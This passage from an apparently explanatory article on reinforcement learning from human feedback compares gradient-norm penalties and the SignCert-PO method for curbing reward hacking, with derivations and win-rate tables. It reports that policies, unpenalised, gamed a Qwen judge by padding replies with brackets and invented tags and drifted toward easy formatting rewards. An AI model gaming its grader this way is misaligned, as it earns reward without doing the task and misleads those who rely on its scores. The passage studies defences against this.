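The rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and also rewarded several formatting details. Without a penalty, the policy concentrated on formatting, which was easier to learn. With the gradient penalty, it scored slightly lower on formatting but higher on the problems. On the harder MATH dataset, the gradient penalty also kept the policy from neglecting difficult questions. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 11.7% to about 15% in the first 250 steps under both methods. By step 1,000, it had fallen to 14.3% without the penalty and risen to 16.2% with it.

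The differences were greatest with the judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that graded answers from 1 to 5 and could see the correct solution. Without a penalty on the gradient norm, the policies learned to earn high grades by filling their replies with brackets and invented tags. The norm rose as this began, so trainers could use it as a warning even if they don't penalise it. With the penalty, a policy trained on this judge matched one trained without the penalty on a 4-billion-parameter judge, in about the same time.

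The setup of some comparisons favours the new method. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers didn't tune the strength of either penalty, so a better KL coefficient might have narrowed the gap. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the comparisons for the reward models and judged the resulting policies. The choice of layers also affects the results. On Reddit summaries, the method's win rate at one strength was 58.4% when it shifted only the middle layers of Pythia 1B, and 49.1% when it shifted all of them. Both are below the 62.2% that a tuned KL penalty achieved on this task, although the two experiments may have differed in other settings.

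### When an advantage could change sign

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adjust the weight of each reply, whereas a gradient penalty acts on the policy as a whole. They argue that a reward model's error matters most when it flips the sign of an advantage. If a reply's true advantage is 0.6 and the reward model's estimate is 0.3, the update is too small but goes in the right direction. If the true advantage is −0.1 and the estimate is 0.1, training makes a worse-than-average reply more likely.

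Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could flip. A typical reward model computes a list of features $h_j$ for reply $j$ and scores it with a linear layer, $r_j=w^\top h_j+b$. If $\bar h$ is the average feature list for the group of replies to a prompt, the advantage is

$$A_j=w^\top(h_j-\bar h).$$

Now suppose the correct weights are $w+u$ instead of $w$. The advantage changes by $u^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most $\|u\|\,\|h_j-\bar h\|$ in size. The sign therefore can't change unless $\|u\|$ reaches

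$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

A reply's radius is small when the reply's score is close to the group's average or when its features are unusual for the group.

If the error in the weights can be as large as $\epsilon$, the worst case moves the advantage towards zero, and possibly past it, by $\epsilon\|h_j-\bar h\|$. SignCert-PO trains on this worst case, which equals the original advantage times a weight:

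$$\tilde A_j=\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big)A_j.$$

The table shows three replies with $\epsilon=0.05$.

| Advantage $A$ | Feature distance | Radius | Weight | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.04 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

The method doesn't clip negative weights to zero, so training makes the last reply slightly less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. This reversal is strongest for replies that are almost exactly average. With a feature distance of 5, an advantage of 0.001 becomes −0.249, and one of −0.001 becomes 0.249. Reversals are common because the algorithm sets $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of each batch falls below it. The best share for Pythia 1B was 40%.

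Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and three other safeguards. One is an ensemble of three reward models, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement among them. BSPO discourages replies that the starting policy would hardly ever produce. AdvPO estimates the reward model's uncertainty from its training data and optimises against a pessimistic reward. The table gives win rates against reference replies, as judged by a gold model.

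| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
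| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO won in five of the six settings and took no longer per step than Dr.GRPO. Its largest lead, on summaries with Pythia 1B, arose mostly because the other methods collapsed late in training. Dr.GRPO's win rate there peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%. Stopping both methods at their peaks would have reduced the gap between them from 39 points to about 6, though someone training without a gold model might not know when to stop. On the same task, a separate Gemma judge gave lower win rates but ranked the five training methods in the same order.

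On summaries with Qwen 1.5B, SignCert-PO clearly lost to BSPO, which reached 78.3%, and was slightly behind Dr.GRPO. It also lost with Pythia 1B when the reward model had trained on about 2.3 million comparisons and overfitted. Dr.GRPO reached 64.1% there, while SignCert-PO reached at most 56.1%, whatever the value of $\epsilon$. With a very weak KL penalty ($\beta=0.001$), SignCert-PO collapsed as Dr.GRPO did. In all these experiments, the researchers picked each method's settings by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, so the published figures are probably somewhat optimistic for every method.

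The weights vary mostly with the size of the advantage, since feature distances differ less. A simpler version that ignores feature distance still reached 54.3% on summaries with Pythia 1B, compared with 60.0% for the full method. The radius covers only errors in the final scoring layer, and smaller errors elsewhere in the network can flip the advantage's sign. Still, when the researchers perturbed the whole reward model, replies with a larger radius tended to keep their signs, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

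A large error in one reply's score can also flip the signs of other replies' advantages, because it moves the group's average. In the four-answer example from the first section, overrating answer A raised the average above the good answer C's score. Retraining the reward model on the policy's current replies addresses such errors more directly. This raised Dr.GRPO's win rate to 57.6% on summaries with Pythia 1B, and adding SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3%.

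### Flat at the start and flat at the end

Razin and colleagues proved that a policy learns slowly when its replies all get similar scores, because the objective is then nearly flat. Ackermann and colleagues instead look for flat regions. The results are compatible because they concern different stages of training. At the start, a small gradient means that the policy still has much to learn but gets little signal. At the end, it can mean that the policy already earns high reward and that small changes to the policy barely affect that reward.

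In the Pythia run with resets, the gradient was large while the reward was rising and small after it levelled off. A centred sigmoid reward builds the same pattern into the scores, since it is steepest near the policy's starting level and nearly flat far above it. Similarly, the discriminator of an image GAN should have a useful slope early in training and be flat at the end.

However, a gradient penalty applies from the first step, so it could also weaken early learning. Three comparisons using 1.5-billion-parameter policies showed no sign of this. The runs with the gradient penalty reached their stopping points after 22, 9 and 17 minutes, while the corresponding runs with a KL penalty took 30, 41 and 20 minutes. But the gradient-penalty runs used a higher learning rate, which may explain their speed.

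SignCert-PO could do more harm when a reward model ranks replies correctly but scores them very close together on some prompts. Suppose the scores for a fifth of the prompts are in the right order but a thousand times closer together than the rest. If feature distances are similar across prompts and $\epsilon$ is set at the 40% mark, nearly all the replies to those prompts would have a radius far below $\epsilon$, and their negative weights would reverse a correct ranking.

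Neither group tested the two claims together. Ackermann and colleagues didn't vary the reward variance at the start of training, and Razin and colleagues didn't measure the sharpness of the final optimum. A direct test would be to train policies on equally accurate reward models with different reward variances, with and without a gradient penalty, and measure the early gain in true reward and the sharpness of the final optimum.
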